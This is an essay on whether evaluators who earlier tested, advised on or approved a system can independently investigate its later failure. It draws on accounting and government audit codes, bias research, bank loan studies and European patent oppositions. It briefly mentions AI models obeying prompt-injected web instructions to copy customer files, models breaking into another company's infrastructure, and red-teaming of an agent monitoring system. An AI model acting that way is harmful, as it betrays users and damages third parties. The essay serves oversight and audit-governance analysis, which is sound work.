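# Independence of auditors who earlier advised on or approved the systems they assess

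## What it means to audit a system one has advised on or approved

Auditor independence is the principle that whoever checks an organisation's accounts, systems or decisions should have no ties that could bias the result. Most discussion of it concerns money, but a separate problem arises when the auditor has already tested the system, suggested changes to it, or approved it. Accountants, government auditors, regulators and courts have long had rules for this, and the outside bodies that test artificial intelligence (AI) models for their developers now face the same problem.

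In a hypothetical case, a developer lets an outside evaluator test a new model in March, before release. The evaluator finds that when the model has access to a user's files, it will obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The evaluator recommends a filter to remove such instructions. The developer builds the filter, the evaluator reruns its tests, and the evaluator's lead tells the developer that release now looks reasonable. In September an attacker uses the released model to copy files from several hundred customers, and the developer asks the same evaluator to find out what went wrong.

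The choice makes some sense, since no other outside body knows the model as well. But a full investigation would have to cover whether the March tests were good enough and whether anyone should have called the release reasonable, and the evaluator would be judging its own work on both points. What the evaluator did before the investigation is its prior involvement. That work was ex ante (before the decision to release), while the investigation is ex post (after it).

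Evaluators already do both kinds of job, though so far the best-known examples come from different companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluator METR spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's infrastructure. The Anthropic job gave METR no stake in the OpenAI incident. The invented case would have been real if both jobs had been at one company and the monitoring had missed the break-in.

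### Audit, evaluation, advice and approval

People who work on AI use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. In an audit, which is more formal, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The March tests were an evaluation, but the September job is an audit or something very close to one, because customers and regulators will want to rely on its conclusion.

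Advice is a recommendation that the developer may ignore. Approval is consent that a law, a contract or the developer's own policy requires before release. "Release looks reasonable" is formally advice, but it differs little from approval if the developer's managers had no other serious basis for their decision. The Yellow Book, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s standards for government auditors, treats a service as a management responsibility if managers are meant to use it as their primary basis for a decision that matters to the audit. It also treats choosing which recommendations to carry out as management's job. An evaluator that recommends a filter is therefore still advising, but it takes on management's role if it decides that the developer will install the filter.

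Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they audit, regularly advise on the systems they assess. *Independence and Objectivity* (2011), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, starts from a definition of internal auditing as both an assurance and a consulting activity. Managers build the auditors' recommendations into their processes, which the auditors then evaluate.

### Independence of mind and in appearance

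The most widely used rules on independence come from the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which more than 130 jurisdictions have adopted or use in some form. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reprints the current edition for its members. The code distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor had lost its integrity, objectivity or professional scepticism. The third party need not be an accountant but weighs all the relevant facts that the auditor knows or ought to know, so suspicion formed without those facts does not count.

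The September investigation suggests that independence in appearance matters beyond public relations. Suppose the investigators have independence of mind and would willingly publish that their March tests were poor. Outsiders cannot see this. They see only that the evaluator called the release reasonable and now reports that nobody could have foreseen the attack. That may well be true, but a biased investigator would have written the same thing, so even an honest evaluator's report is less persuasive than the same report from someone with no earlier involvement.

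The IIA divides the subject differently, defining independence as freedom from conditions that threaten unbiased work and objectivity as an unbiased mental attitude. An auditor can have either without the other. Independence in this sense is easier to measure and protect because reporting lines and past engagements are matters of fact. This partly explains why written rules focus more on ties than on attitudes.

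### Why self-review differs from self-interest

The code that ACCA reprints describes five kinds of threat. Self-interest is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the auditor's judgement. Self-review is the threat that an auditor will not properly evaluate its own or a colleague's earlier judgement or work when the present job relies on it. Advocacy is the threat that the auditor will promote a client's position so far that the auditor is no longer objective. Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship will make the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. Intimidation is the threat that actual or perceived pressure will deter the auditor from acting objectively.

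GAO lists seven threats to auditor independence: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, bias (from political or ideological conviction, for instance), undue influence from outside, the structural threat that comes from an audit body's place within government, and management participation. The last bears directly on approval, because an auditor who takes on a management function has helped to make the decision. GAO holds that no safeguard, such as a second reviewer or a separate team, could reduce that threat to an acceptable level.

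Self-review and self-interest are different problems, but they are easily confused because they so often occur together in company audits, where the firm that sold the advice also wants to keep the client. If the evaluator in the March case were a university group that charged nothing, held no shares in the developer and wanted no further work from it, it would have no financial interest in what the investigation finds. It would still have to decide whether its own tests were adequate, and it could innocently get this wrong by treating the March result as settled and looking for the cause elsewhere.

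Under the accountants' code in ACCA's edition, a firm considering a non-audit service for an audit client, such as advice or system design, must test for self-review by asking whether the results will form part of, or affect, the records, controls or statements it will audit, and whether the audit team will evaluate or rely on the judgements behind that work. In the AI case, both answers are yes, because the filter is part of the system and the September team must evaluate the judgement that it was sufficient. The test does not mention payment, so the answers are the same whatever the evaluator charged. Sending a different employee in September does not remove the threat, because the definition covers the work of colleagues, though the code lists separate staff among the possible safeguards.

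The two threats can overlap. One of GAO's examples of a self-interest threat is an audit organisation that discovers a significant error in its own earlier work. The university group would begin the investigation with only a self-review threat, and would acquire a self-interest threat when it found its mistake, because it could lose its reputation by publishing the mistake.

Even so, a measure that reduces one threat can leave the other in place. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that a separately governed fund should collect money from AI companies and then select, assign and pay the verifiers. This would weaken the self-interest threat, but it would not address self-review if the fund assigned the March evaluator to the September investigation. They also propose that verifiers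 should not sell remediation or advisory services to the companies they evaluate, which comes closer to addressing self-review. Read literally, however, this rule would not cover the university group, which gave its recommendation for free.

Changing who commissions the investigation also has little effect. When a legislature orders an audit of an agency, GAO requires the auditor to be independent of the agency. By the same logic, the evaluator's earlier work for the developer would matter just as much if a regulator ordered the September investigation.

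### Degrees of prior involvement

How much the evaluator has at stake in September depends on what it did in March. The table lists forms of involvement from weakest to strongest, along with what an evaluator might have to admit after a later failure. The evaluator in the case did not do everything listed.

| What the assessor did | What this would look like in March | What it would have to admit if the system failed |
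|---|---|---|
| Observed | Sat in on the developer's safety meetings | It was in the room, and it missed the problem or kept quiet |
| Reported a test result | Told the developer how often hidden instructions worked | Its measurement was wrong, or it measured the wrong thing |
| Recommended a change | Proposed the filter | The remedy it proposed was inadequate |
| Designed or repaired a part | Wrote the filter | The part that failed was its own |
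| Advised on the decision | Told the developer that release looked reasonable | It thought the remaining risk acceptable, and misjudged it |
| Approved the decision | Gave a consent that the developer needed | It could have stopped the release and did not |

The evaluator in the case reported results, recommended the filter and advised on the release, so it could have to make three of these admissions at once.

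The weaker forms of involvement are common and often do good. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. It would be a mistake to want less of this testing. Yet even supplying a test result, without any advice, can lead to self-review. One of GAO's examples is an auditor that prepared the original data behind the records it is now auditing. Suppose the developer copied the March figures into its risk report, a written assessment of the risks from its models. If the September job includes an audit of that report, the evaluator will be auditing figures it produced.

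Whether a recommendation threatens independence depends largely on how far the auditor goes. GAO regards informal advice during an audit as routine and does not class it as a non-audit service. But an auditor that writes management's plan for correcting the deficiencies it has found creates a management participation threat. Designing a system and then reporting on how well it works is a standard example of a self-review threat. If auditors have built an accounting system that should last for many years, that threat can persist into later audits. An evaluator that wrote the filter would be in the same position for as long as the filter stayed in the model.

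The order of the table is only a rule of thumb. An evaluator that contributed a small logging script has built part of the system, but it probably has less to fear from the investigation than one that advised the board to release. The question under investigation matters too. For some kinds of audit, GAO permits otherwise forbidden services if they do not relate to the specific subject matter. The March tests hardly matter if the September question is simply whether the developer told its customers promptly, but they matter a great deal if it is whether the model should have been released at all.

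The system that failed may also differ from the one the evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue, sensibly, that a finding should apply only to a defined version and use of a system, and that an updated model needs reassessment. But this allows an evaluator to argue that the model that failed in September was slightly different from the one it saw in March. That defence may be sound, but an evaluator with a mistake to hide would want to believe it, which is a good reason to have someone else decide whether it holds.

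### Three meanings of "funding"

An audit body may advise on or approve the funding of something it later audits. Some public audit bodies must approve a payment before a ministry makes it, a check known as pre-audit, and later audit the programme that received the money. The audit body need not benefit financially, but it was previously involved in the programme, so the degrees above apply. GAO lists helping to review budget submissions among the services that would generally not threaten a government auditor's independence, but authorising or approving the audited body's transactions does impair it.

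Taking pay from the audited body creates a separate threat, self-interest, whether or not the auditor has any history with the system. ACCA's edition of the code accepts that clients usually negotiate and pay the fees, but states that this creates a self-interest threat and might create an intimidation threat. Once a client of public importance, such as a listed company, has supplied more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider an outside review before it issues its opinion. After five such years it must normally step down. An evaluator with six equally large customers would exceed 15% with each of them. AI developers currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that this gives providers who want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

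An evaluator and a developer may also share a donor, as when a foundation supports a non-profit evaluator and has also given money to the developer or invested in it. This can happen even if no money passes between the two and the evaluator has never seen the model before. Neither of the two lists of threats names this tie. It could create self-interest if the evaluator expects the donor to dislike a harsh finding, or bias if the donor tends to support people with the same convictions. Such bias would add to an existing problem, since Kalkar and colleagues describe evaluators and developers' staff who already share professional networks and ideas about AI risk. Whether a shared donor matters in a given case depends on facts that outsiders seldom have, such as how much of the evaluator's budget the donor supplies. *Audit Cards* (2025), a template for reporting the context of AI evaluations,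 has a checklist question about relationships between the auditors and the organisation under evaluation that is broad enough to bring out such facts.

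## How having approved something changes a later judgement of it

The person who led the March tests and told the developer that release looked reasonable could reach the wrong conclusion in September without being dishonest. She may cling to the March judgement because she made it. She may interpret the new evidence as supporting it, or remember the tests as more thorough than they were. She may also see that the tests were poor and keep quiet because admitting it would damage her and her employer. She clearly knows what she is doing only in that last case. This matters because the threat of someone else finding a mistake will influence a person who is hiding it, but not one who sincerely believes there was no mistake.

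### Commitment to an earlier choice

Escalation of commitment is psychologists' term for people's tendency to support a course of action more firmly when it goes badly because they chose it themselves. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) tested whether this affects how people judge an employee. They gave 298 business students two years of disappointing results for an employee who had been promoted. Some of the students had chosen the employee from three candidates, and the researchers told the rest that someone else had made the choice. The students who had chosen the employee gave consistently more favourable ratings. Their own careers did not depend on the ratings, so the experiment comes close to separating commitment from self-interest.

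The experiment does less well at separating the effect of commitment from honest opinion. A student who promoted a candidate presumably saw something good in them, and could reasonably put two bad years down to bad luck. A student in the other group might have preferred someone else from the start. Part of the gap may therefore come from students who had formed a view on decent grounds and did not think two years of figures were enough to overturn it.

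Kramer and Maas (2014), in *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation*, largely avoid this difficulty by controlling whether participants, who played a manager, had recommended for or against an employee's promotion. The participants' later ratings still followed the recommendation.

Other laboratory work mostly agrees. In *Bias in performance ratings* (2008), 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a second session, they rated the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected or a third person. The experiment replicated the escalation effect. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* compares managers who had hired an employee, had to work with someone they had turned down, or had no say in the hiring. The bias appeared in all four versions of the experiment, with managers favouring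 employees they had hired or judging others harshly.

Commitment pulls a later judgement towards the earlier one, whether that was favourable or not, so it can also make an assessor too harsh, which is easy to overlook. If the evaluator's lead had advised against release in March and the developer had gone ahead anyway, she might be too quick in September to blame the weakness she had warned about. Outsiders would probably see her as unusually independent because she had stood up to the developer, but she would still have an earlier judgement to vindicate.

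Not every study has found the effect. In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Managerial Decision Making*, Morrison (2013) put 170 participants through a hiring simulation to test for escalating commitment and two related biases. Overall, the results did not support her hypotheses. One thesis using its own simulation cannot outweigh the experiments above, but many of its participants were professors or managers, who should resemble professional auditors more closely than business students do. Journals also tend to favour positive findings, so the published experiments may make the effect look more dependable than it is. Researchers also cannot use ratings of an imaginary salesperson to estimate how large the effect would be in an audit.

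### Reading new evidence in favour of the old decision

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reviews psychological research on how people weigh evidence when they have a stake in the answer. People focus on evidence that supports the conclusion they want, and when they cannot ignore contrary evidence, they examine it more critically than the rest. This happens even when people on opposite sides of a question have identical information. The paper cites studies in which professionals showed the same biases as everyone else, although some observers have suggested that professional auditors might be less prone to them.

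Suppose the September investigators find two entries in the system's logs. One suggests that the attacker hid instructions in an unusual file format that nobody had thought to test. The other suggests that the filter let through a plain-text instruction of the kind it was built to stop. The lead accepts the first entry and asks an engineer to check whether the second is a logging error. Checking for logging errors is good practice, but she did not ask for the same check on the first entry. A reader of the final report would see only a careful investigation that had discarded one piece of unreliable data.

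Some doubt about the second entry would be justified. If the filter stopped 490 of 500 attacks in March, a report that it missed an easy one is worth checking. An outsider who knew the March results would have equal reason to doubt the report. The lead is biased only if she doubts it more than that because the results were hers. This bias is hard to detect in a single case, because one would need to know how an equally well-informed outsider would have reacted to the same logs.

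Kramer and Maas identify selective attention as a cause of the bias in their experiment. The participants read a balanced scorecard, a performance report that combines financial measures with others, such as customer satisfaction. A rater could reach a favourable verdict on such a report by dwelling on the favourable measures, without misreading any figure. Safety evidence about AI models also tends to mix several kinds of measure.

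An auditor's bias may be stronger because the task is to judge someone else's work. Moore and colleagues cite research in which people were more cautious about indulging a bias when they made their own proposal than when they only accepted or rejected someone else's. Company auditors only accept or reject, since the client prepares the accounts and the auditor decides whether they comply with the rules. By analogy, the September investigators would have more room for bias if the developer's staff wrote the first account of the failure and asked them to confirm it than if they wrote their own.

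### Remembering one's own work as better than it was

Memory can cause a similar error before the investigators open any logs. In March the team may have discussed testing the system with instructions hidden in email attachments, but run out of time and tested only web pages. Six months later the lead may remember the discussion as a test. She may also remember the team's conclusion as confident and forget that two colleagues had doubts.

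Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to remember the option one chose as better, and the rejected options as worse, than they seemed at the time. In *The impact of hiring directors' choice-supportive bias and escalation of commitment*, Zorn, DeGhetto and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to company directors who helped hire a chief executive who is now failing, and who must decide how to pay that person or whether to dismiss them.

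A written record can correct memory errors in a way it cannot correct biased reading. If the March test plan lists only web pages, the lead will find out that she was wrong about the attachments, but no document can show in the same way that she was too hard on a log entry. The evidence for memory as a separate cause is weaker, however. The hiring experiments measured ratings, and a manager who remembers a candidate too favorably will give much the same rating as one who remembers accurately but feels committed. Memory seems very likely to play some part, but those ratings cannot show how much.

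### Fear for one's reputation

The best field evidence concerns people who probably knew, or could easily have found out, that something was wrong. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers in the Argentine business of a multinational bank. Each officer recommended how much the bank should lend to a firm and then gave the firm a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's earlier recommendation. The bank recommended that no officer keep the same firm for more than three years, so officers could anticipate a handover, and its timing was unrelated to how well the firm was doing.

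The data cover 1,248 firms and 100 officers from December 1997 to December 2004, but the comparison of ratings stops at the end of 2001. To allow for real changes in the firms, Hertzberg and colleagues compared each officer's ratings with those that other banks gave the same firm in the same month. During the first two years of a relationship, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than the other banks' and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers had allowed for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, with a handover close, the difference was 28 percentage points.

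Two checks make other explanations less likely. The same improvement appeared among officers who ended up keeping the firm beyond the third year, so it came from the prospect of a handover, not the handover itself. A second rating, which the bank's computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history without the officer's opinion, showed no such pattern.

The officers had reason to worry about their careers. When an officer downgraded a firm in the third year of the relationship, the number of firms she managed later fell by 15%. If she said nothing and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. Successors who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no harm. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure, did not change their reporting as a handover approached. The pattern was stronger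 among officers who had arranged more than the median amount of lending, and so had more of their own decisions to protect.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain these results with a small model. The bank starts by thinking an officer equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer makes a sound loan with probability *p*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is unsound, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. An officer who reports that her own loan has gone bad reveals both a poor lending decision and a good eye for trouble. The probability that she is skilled then becomes

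(1 − *p*)*q* / [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)].

This is less than one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Honesty therefore hurts her whenever a loan's quality is better evidence of skill than the ability to notice that the loan has failed.

An officer who would otherwise hide a bad loan can do better by reporting it if a successor might expose it. Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.75, that the bank expects officers to report honestly, and that the state of the loan does not change. If an officer reports her bad loan, the bank puts the chance that she is skilled at 43%. If she stays silent and nobody else ever looks, the bank puts it at 52%, so she does better by saying nothing. Now suppose that a successor will take over and has an even chance of noticing the problem. If the successor exposes it, the bank's estimate falls to 8%, because the officer seems both to have made a bad loan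 and to have missed the problem. If the successor notices nothing, the estimate is 62%. The average is 35%, which is lower than the 43% she would get by reporting the problem herself.

The findings do not depend on the model's details, and the published version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010), reports the same basic result. It is unclear whether the officers had known the bad news all along. An officer who expects a handover may disclose what she has been hiding, or she may start looking properly for the first time. In both cases, her earlier ratings were less accurate than she could have made them.

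The September investigation differs from this in one respect, because the attack is already public. The evaluator's lead could still conceal whether the March tests should have predicted it. Nobody will investigate after her unless someone arranges it, so she is like a loan officer who expects to keep handling the same firm.

Other studies of banks point in the same direction, though they separate the causes less well. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. When senior managers left, the bank was more likely to set money aside for loan losses and to write off bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict which managers would leave, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that banks with bad loans were dismissing the people responsible.

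Staw and colleagues interpret their result as evidence of commitment, arguing that managers responsible for the loans could not bring themselves to give up on them. But concern for reputation would produce the same result, because a new manager can write off a predecessor's loans without being blamed for them, as the new loan officers in Argentina could. The figures support the claim that responsibility for a decision delays its correction, but they do not show whether the departing managers were deceiving themselves or their shareholders.

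Replacing the person who made the decision can also have side effects. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending, but that some decision makers resisted downgrading their borrowers' risk ratings. People who expect to be monitored more closely or replaced if they admit a problem have a reason not to admit it. *Costs of Job Rotation* shows that rotation can also hinder performance, because an officer and her successor can each blame the other when the relevant information is hard to verify.

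### Whether people notice their own bias

The loan officers responded to a threat, which suggests that some of what they did was deliberate. Moore and colleagues argue that among auditors, unconscious bias is much more common than deliberate corruption. They say most professionals do not notice the gradual build-up of pressure to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. Economic models of auditing, by contrast, usually assume that an auditor decides either to do an honest audit or to collude with the client's managers.

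In their account, a respectable auditor comes to approve false accounts over several years. In the first year, the client uses an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow, and the auditor lets it pass. In the second year, the client goes slightly further. The auditor lets this pass too, because objecting would raise the question of why they hadn't objected before. In the third year, the auditor endorses accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they did. Unconscious bias can therefore turn into conscious concealment, and the auditor may never have decided to become dishonest. The same could happen to an evaluator that assesses each new model from the same developer and accepts slightly weaker safeguards each time.

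Moore and colleagues offer this sequence as a hypothesis about cases such as Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron, but do not test it. The psychological findings behind it are better established. Moore and colleagues also point out that people tend to risk a larger loss later to avoid a certain loss now. An auditor would lose income and standing immediately by admitting a mistake, but might never be found out if they stayed quiet.

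If professionals can be biased without knowing it, their own assurances that they are impartial are worth very little. In 2000 Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' institute, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have meant it, but an auditor who was unknowingly biased would sincerely say the same.

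The theory also changes what would count as proof. At the SEC's hearings that year, commissioners looked for an email or memo showing that an auditor had knowingly slanted an audit to protect consulting work. The profession's lobbyists replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues answer that an unconscious bias leaves no such memo. They compare the search to trying to prove that smoking caused a particular patient's cancer, since the effect may be real across many cases but impossible to demonstrate in any one.

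This is a fair point, but even if the theory predicts that evidence of intent will be missing, its absence cannot support the theory, because honest auditors would leave no incriminating memos either. The argument therefore needs evidence from groups of cases. That evidence is disputed for audits themselves, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies of consulting fees have reached conflicting conclusions.

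A second difficulty is that most of the research they rely on is about people who stand to gain something, so it is more relevant to self-interest than to self-review. It would apply only partly to the university group that tested the model for free. The research on escalation applies best to self-review, because the auditor in the year-by-year account is protecting earlier decisions as well as income.

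The Argentine results limit how much moral seduction can explain, though they do not refute it. If the officers had sincerely believed their optimistic ratings, it is hard to see why those beliefs would have changed so sharply as the date for a successor to take over approached. Perhaps the prospect of a successor made them think harder and find doubts they had avoided examining. That would be something between lying and sincere error, and it may be the most realistic description of many auditors too.

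Moore and colleagues cite research finding that accountability can help, depending on whom people must answer to. People who must justify a past decision to a powerful audience whose views they know tend to look for reasons they were right. They think more self-critically if they respect the audience's expertise and cannot easily guess its opinion. An investigator who reports only to the developer's managers and knows what they hope to hear is in the worse of these two positions.

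### Patent examiners who judge their own grants

Oppositions at the European Patent Office (EPO) are closer to a direct test, because an examiner who approved a patent sometimes helps decide whether it should have been granted, and sometimes does not. A division of three examiners decides whether to grant a patent, with one of them, the primary examiner, doing most of the work. For nine months after the grant, anyone else, usually a competitor, can file an opposition. A second panel, the opposition division, then decides whether the patent stands.

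Article 19(2) of the European Patent Convention governs who may sit on that second panel. The panel must have three technically qualified examiners, at least two of whom took no part in granting the patent. The third may come from the original division and may prepare the case for the other two, but may not be the chairman. If the panel adds a legally qualified examiner, that person must also have taken no part in granting the patent.

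In the open letter *Dear Mr. President A word on the composition of the Opposition Division*, Köllner (2024) urges the EPO's president to stop seating the original examiner and describes how the compromise came about. When governments negotiated the convention, several observer organisations wanted to exclude everyone who had worked on the grant. They failed to win a majority because delegates thought a member who already knew the file would save time. Later case law added the reassurance that the other two members could outvote the original examiner.

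Köllner doubts that a majority of newcomers protects a panel from the original examiner's influence, since opinions in small groups tend to converge during discussion. The examiner may have persuaded the others by the time the panel votes. This seems a good point, particularly when the examiner has prepared the case. A majority of newcomers gives much less protection against a friendly, well-informed member who is slightly wrong than against an openly stubborn one.

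The EPO enforces the rule's limits but has not extended them. In *T 1349/10* (2011), a board of appeal found that a panel had breached the rule because its chairman had signed the decision to grant the patent. In *G 5/91*, the EPO's highest board held that the duty of impartiality applies in principle to examiners as well as appeal judges, but that an objection to a particular panel member depends on the circumstances, so having granted the patent does not automatically disqualify anyone. The second part of Köllner's *Dear Mr. President, A word on the composition of the Opposition Division* (2024) notes that national practice also varies, with France excluding the original examiner from opposition panels and Germany regularly including that examiner.

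Article 19(2) is useful for research because it allows the original examiner to take part in the opposition but does not require it. In *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg (2019) studied more than 33,000 oppositions filed between 1993 and 2011 and found that the examiner who had granted the patent took part in about 68% of them. Participation depended mainly on whether the office had other examiners available with the right expertise.

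Simply comparing panels that include the original examiner with panels that don't could mislead. If examiners volunteered to defend the patents they felt sure of, their panels would uphold more patents even if nobody was biased. A shortage of polymer chemists, by contrast, has little to do with whether a particular polymer patent is valid. When a shortage determines who sits on a panel, the examiner's presence is nearly random among similar patents in the same field and period, so a difference in outcomes would reflect that presence. It isn't completely random because the shortage might also have hurried the original examination and let weaker patents through.

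Gaessler and colleagues studied whether invalidating a patent leads other firms to build on the invention, and found that it does. They used the examiner's presence as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes how often patents are invalidated but should have no other effect on later inventions. The method works only if the examiner's presence affects the outcome of oppositions, so the design assumes the influence that Köllner complains about.

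If panels uphold more patents when the original examiner sits on them, the examiner's influence is not necessarily bias. An examiner who already knows the earlier inventions in a field may rightly see that an objection fails, where two newcomers would have been misled. Some of the additional patents may therefore have been upheld correctly. To show bias, one would also need to know whether panels with or without the original examiner were right more often.

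Köllner tries to answer this by treating the boards of appeal as the standard of correctness. From 2013 to 2022, patent owners were more likely to succeed before an opposition division than before a board of appeal on each of the grounds he compares. He also calculates that losing parties filed appeals equal to 52% of the opposition decisions made in 2022, compared with 20% for German court proceedings on patent validity.

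Neither comparison separates panels that included the original examiner from those that did not, as a test of the examiner's influence would need to. Cases that reach appeal are not typical of all oppositions, and the boards may apply a stricter standard. Patent owners can also appeal, so a high rate of appeals need not mean that opponents distrust the panel. His figures explain why opponents feel that the procedure favours the owner, but they are weak evidence that the original examiner is the reason.

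### Who made the decision and who only advised

Most of this evidence concerns approval, the strongest form of involvement. The students and managers in the hiring experiments chose the employee themselves, and the examiners granted the patent. The Californian study covers senior managers responsible for their banks' lending.

On paper, the loan officers only recommended how much to lend. But they also managed the relationship with the borrower, and their careers suffered when the loan went bad. In practice, the bank treated the recommendation as the officer's own decision. The same could easily happen to an evaluator whose lead said that releasing a model looked reasonable, if the press and the developer's customers later remember the evaluator as the organization that approved it.

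Kramer and Maas provide the clearest evidence about pure advice, since their participants had only recommended for or against a promotion. The result suggests that giving an opinion may be enough to create the bias, though one laboratory experiment on staff appraisals is a weak basis for a rule about auditors. None of these studies tested auditors reviewing a control they had designed, or people who had only run a test or sat in on a meeting. Someone who built the part that failed probably has at least as much to defend as someone who advised on it, and an observer probably has less, but both claims are extrapolations from hiring and lending.

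## What an auditor gains from earlier involvement, and when the gain outweighs the loss

The evaluator that tested the model in March would start the September investigation already knowing how the filter works, where the developer keeps its logs and which engineers understand them. If it kept honest notes, it would also know what it had no time to test, such as email attachments, and could ask about those on the first morning. A newcomer might take a week to discover that nobody had tested them.

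A new auditor's unfamiliarity with the client also costs money. *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (Singer and Zhang, 2018) cites a GAO report that the extra costs in the first year of a company audit can reach 20% of the total. The paper uses DeAngelo's (1981) definition of audit quality, which is the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The argument for using the same assessor is that knowing the system helps them discover problems. But earlier involvement can also make an assessor less willing to report them, and the commitment and selective attention found in the hiring experiments can make discovery less likely too.

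### Whether newcomers miss more

Most of the evidence comes from company audits, because some firms have audited the same client for decades and others have only just started. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. They found that financial reports were of lower quality when the auditor had been in place for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and found no decline at nine years or more.

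*Research Insights*, published by the international accountants' federation (IFAC), summarises a later study of the audits themselves. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) obtained one large firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits. The reviews covered 55 audit activities. Quality was lowest in the auditor's first year with a client, even though the auditors worked significantly more hours. But Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed, had previously audited the client in 80% of the 120 first-year audits. When the researchers excluded those, first-year audits were no worse than the rest.

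Comparisons between new and long-serving auditors can mislead, because companies with bad accounts tend to quarrel with their auditors and replace them. A short relationship may therefore be a result of poor reporting rather than its cause. Singer and Zhang tried to avoid this problem by studying how long errors in published accounts lasted. They counted an auditor's tenure only up to the year in which the error began, so the length of the error could not affect it. In their sample of 3,465 misstatements, errors lasted about 9.4% less time under auditors who had served three years or less than under those with medium tenure, and 6.4% longer under those who had served eleven years or more.

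They also used Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment, since its clients had to change auditors whatever the state of their accounts. Errors that began in 2000 or 2001 ended sooner at Andersen's former clients than at comparable companies that kept their auditor. This fits the case of the Argentine loan officers, whose successors could report bad news without harming themselves. But anyone taking over from Andersen after Enron may also have looked unusually hard. The sample contains only errors that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't record whether the auditor, the company or a regulator found them.

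Among Andersen's former clients, new auditors therefore appear to do worse in one study and better in the other. Both results could be right, because an auditor may carry out many procedures badly at an unfamiliar company and still notice an error that the previous auditor had stopped seeing or did not want to revisit.

Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, give the best reason to doubt that tenure matters much in either direction. They show that auditors and clients who will stay together for long already differ from other pairs at the start. When they followed the same pairs over time, they found no evidence that quality changed. Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, instead estimate a mathematical model of the audit market in which longer tenure makes audits cheaper and better. That result depends on the model's assumptions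 about how firms and clients behave, so Zhou, Weber and Wen's comparison within pairs seems more persuasive.

Finding no change could mean that knowledge and lost independence cancel out, or that neither has much effect. Studies of tenure cannot easily separate the two, because an auditor who has served for ten years has both ten years of knowledge and ten past opinions to defend. A new auditor may also be at a greater disadvantage at an AI developer than in a financial audit, though nobody seems to have measured this. Company accounts follow common rules that a new auditor already knows, whereas a developer's internal monitoring may be unlike anything the auditor has seen.

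### What advisory work adds to an audit

In *Do auditor-provided nonaudit services improve audit effectiveness?*, Joe and Vandervelde (2007) tested whether auditors learn anything useful from advisory work. They gave auditors the papers from a non-audit job, which contained signs that the client was risky. Auditors who had done the job rated the audit risk higher than those who had only reviewed the papers. The researchers found no sign that knowledge carried over when they attributed the same papers to a colleague or to another firm.

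The loss of independence did not depend on personal involvement in the same way. Auditors identified fewer fraud risk factors when their own firm had done the advisory work than when a different firm had. A common remedy is to send a different team from the same organisation. If the result holds for AI evaluators, a different team investigating in September would lack most of what the March team had learned but still have some of the reluctance to find fault. This is a single experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that a separate team combines the benefits of earlier involvement with those of independence.

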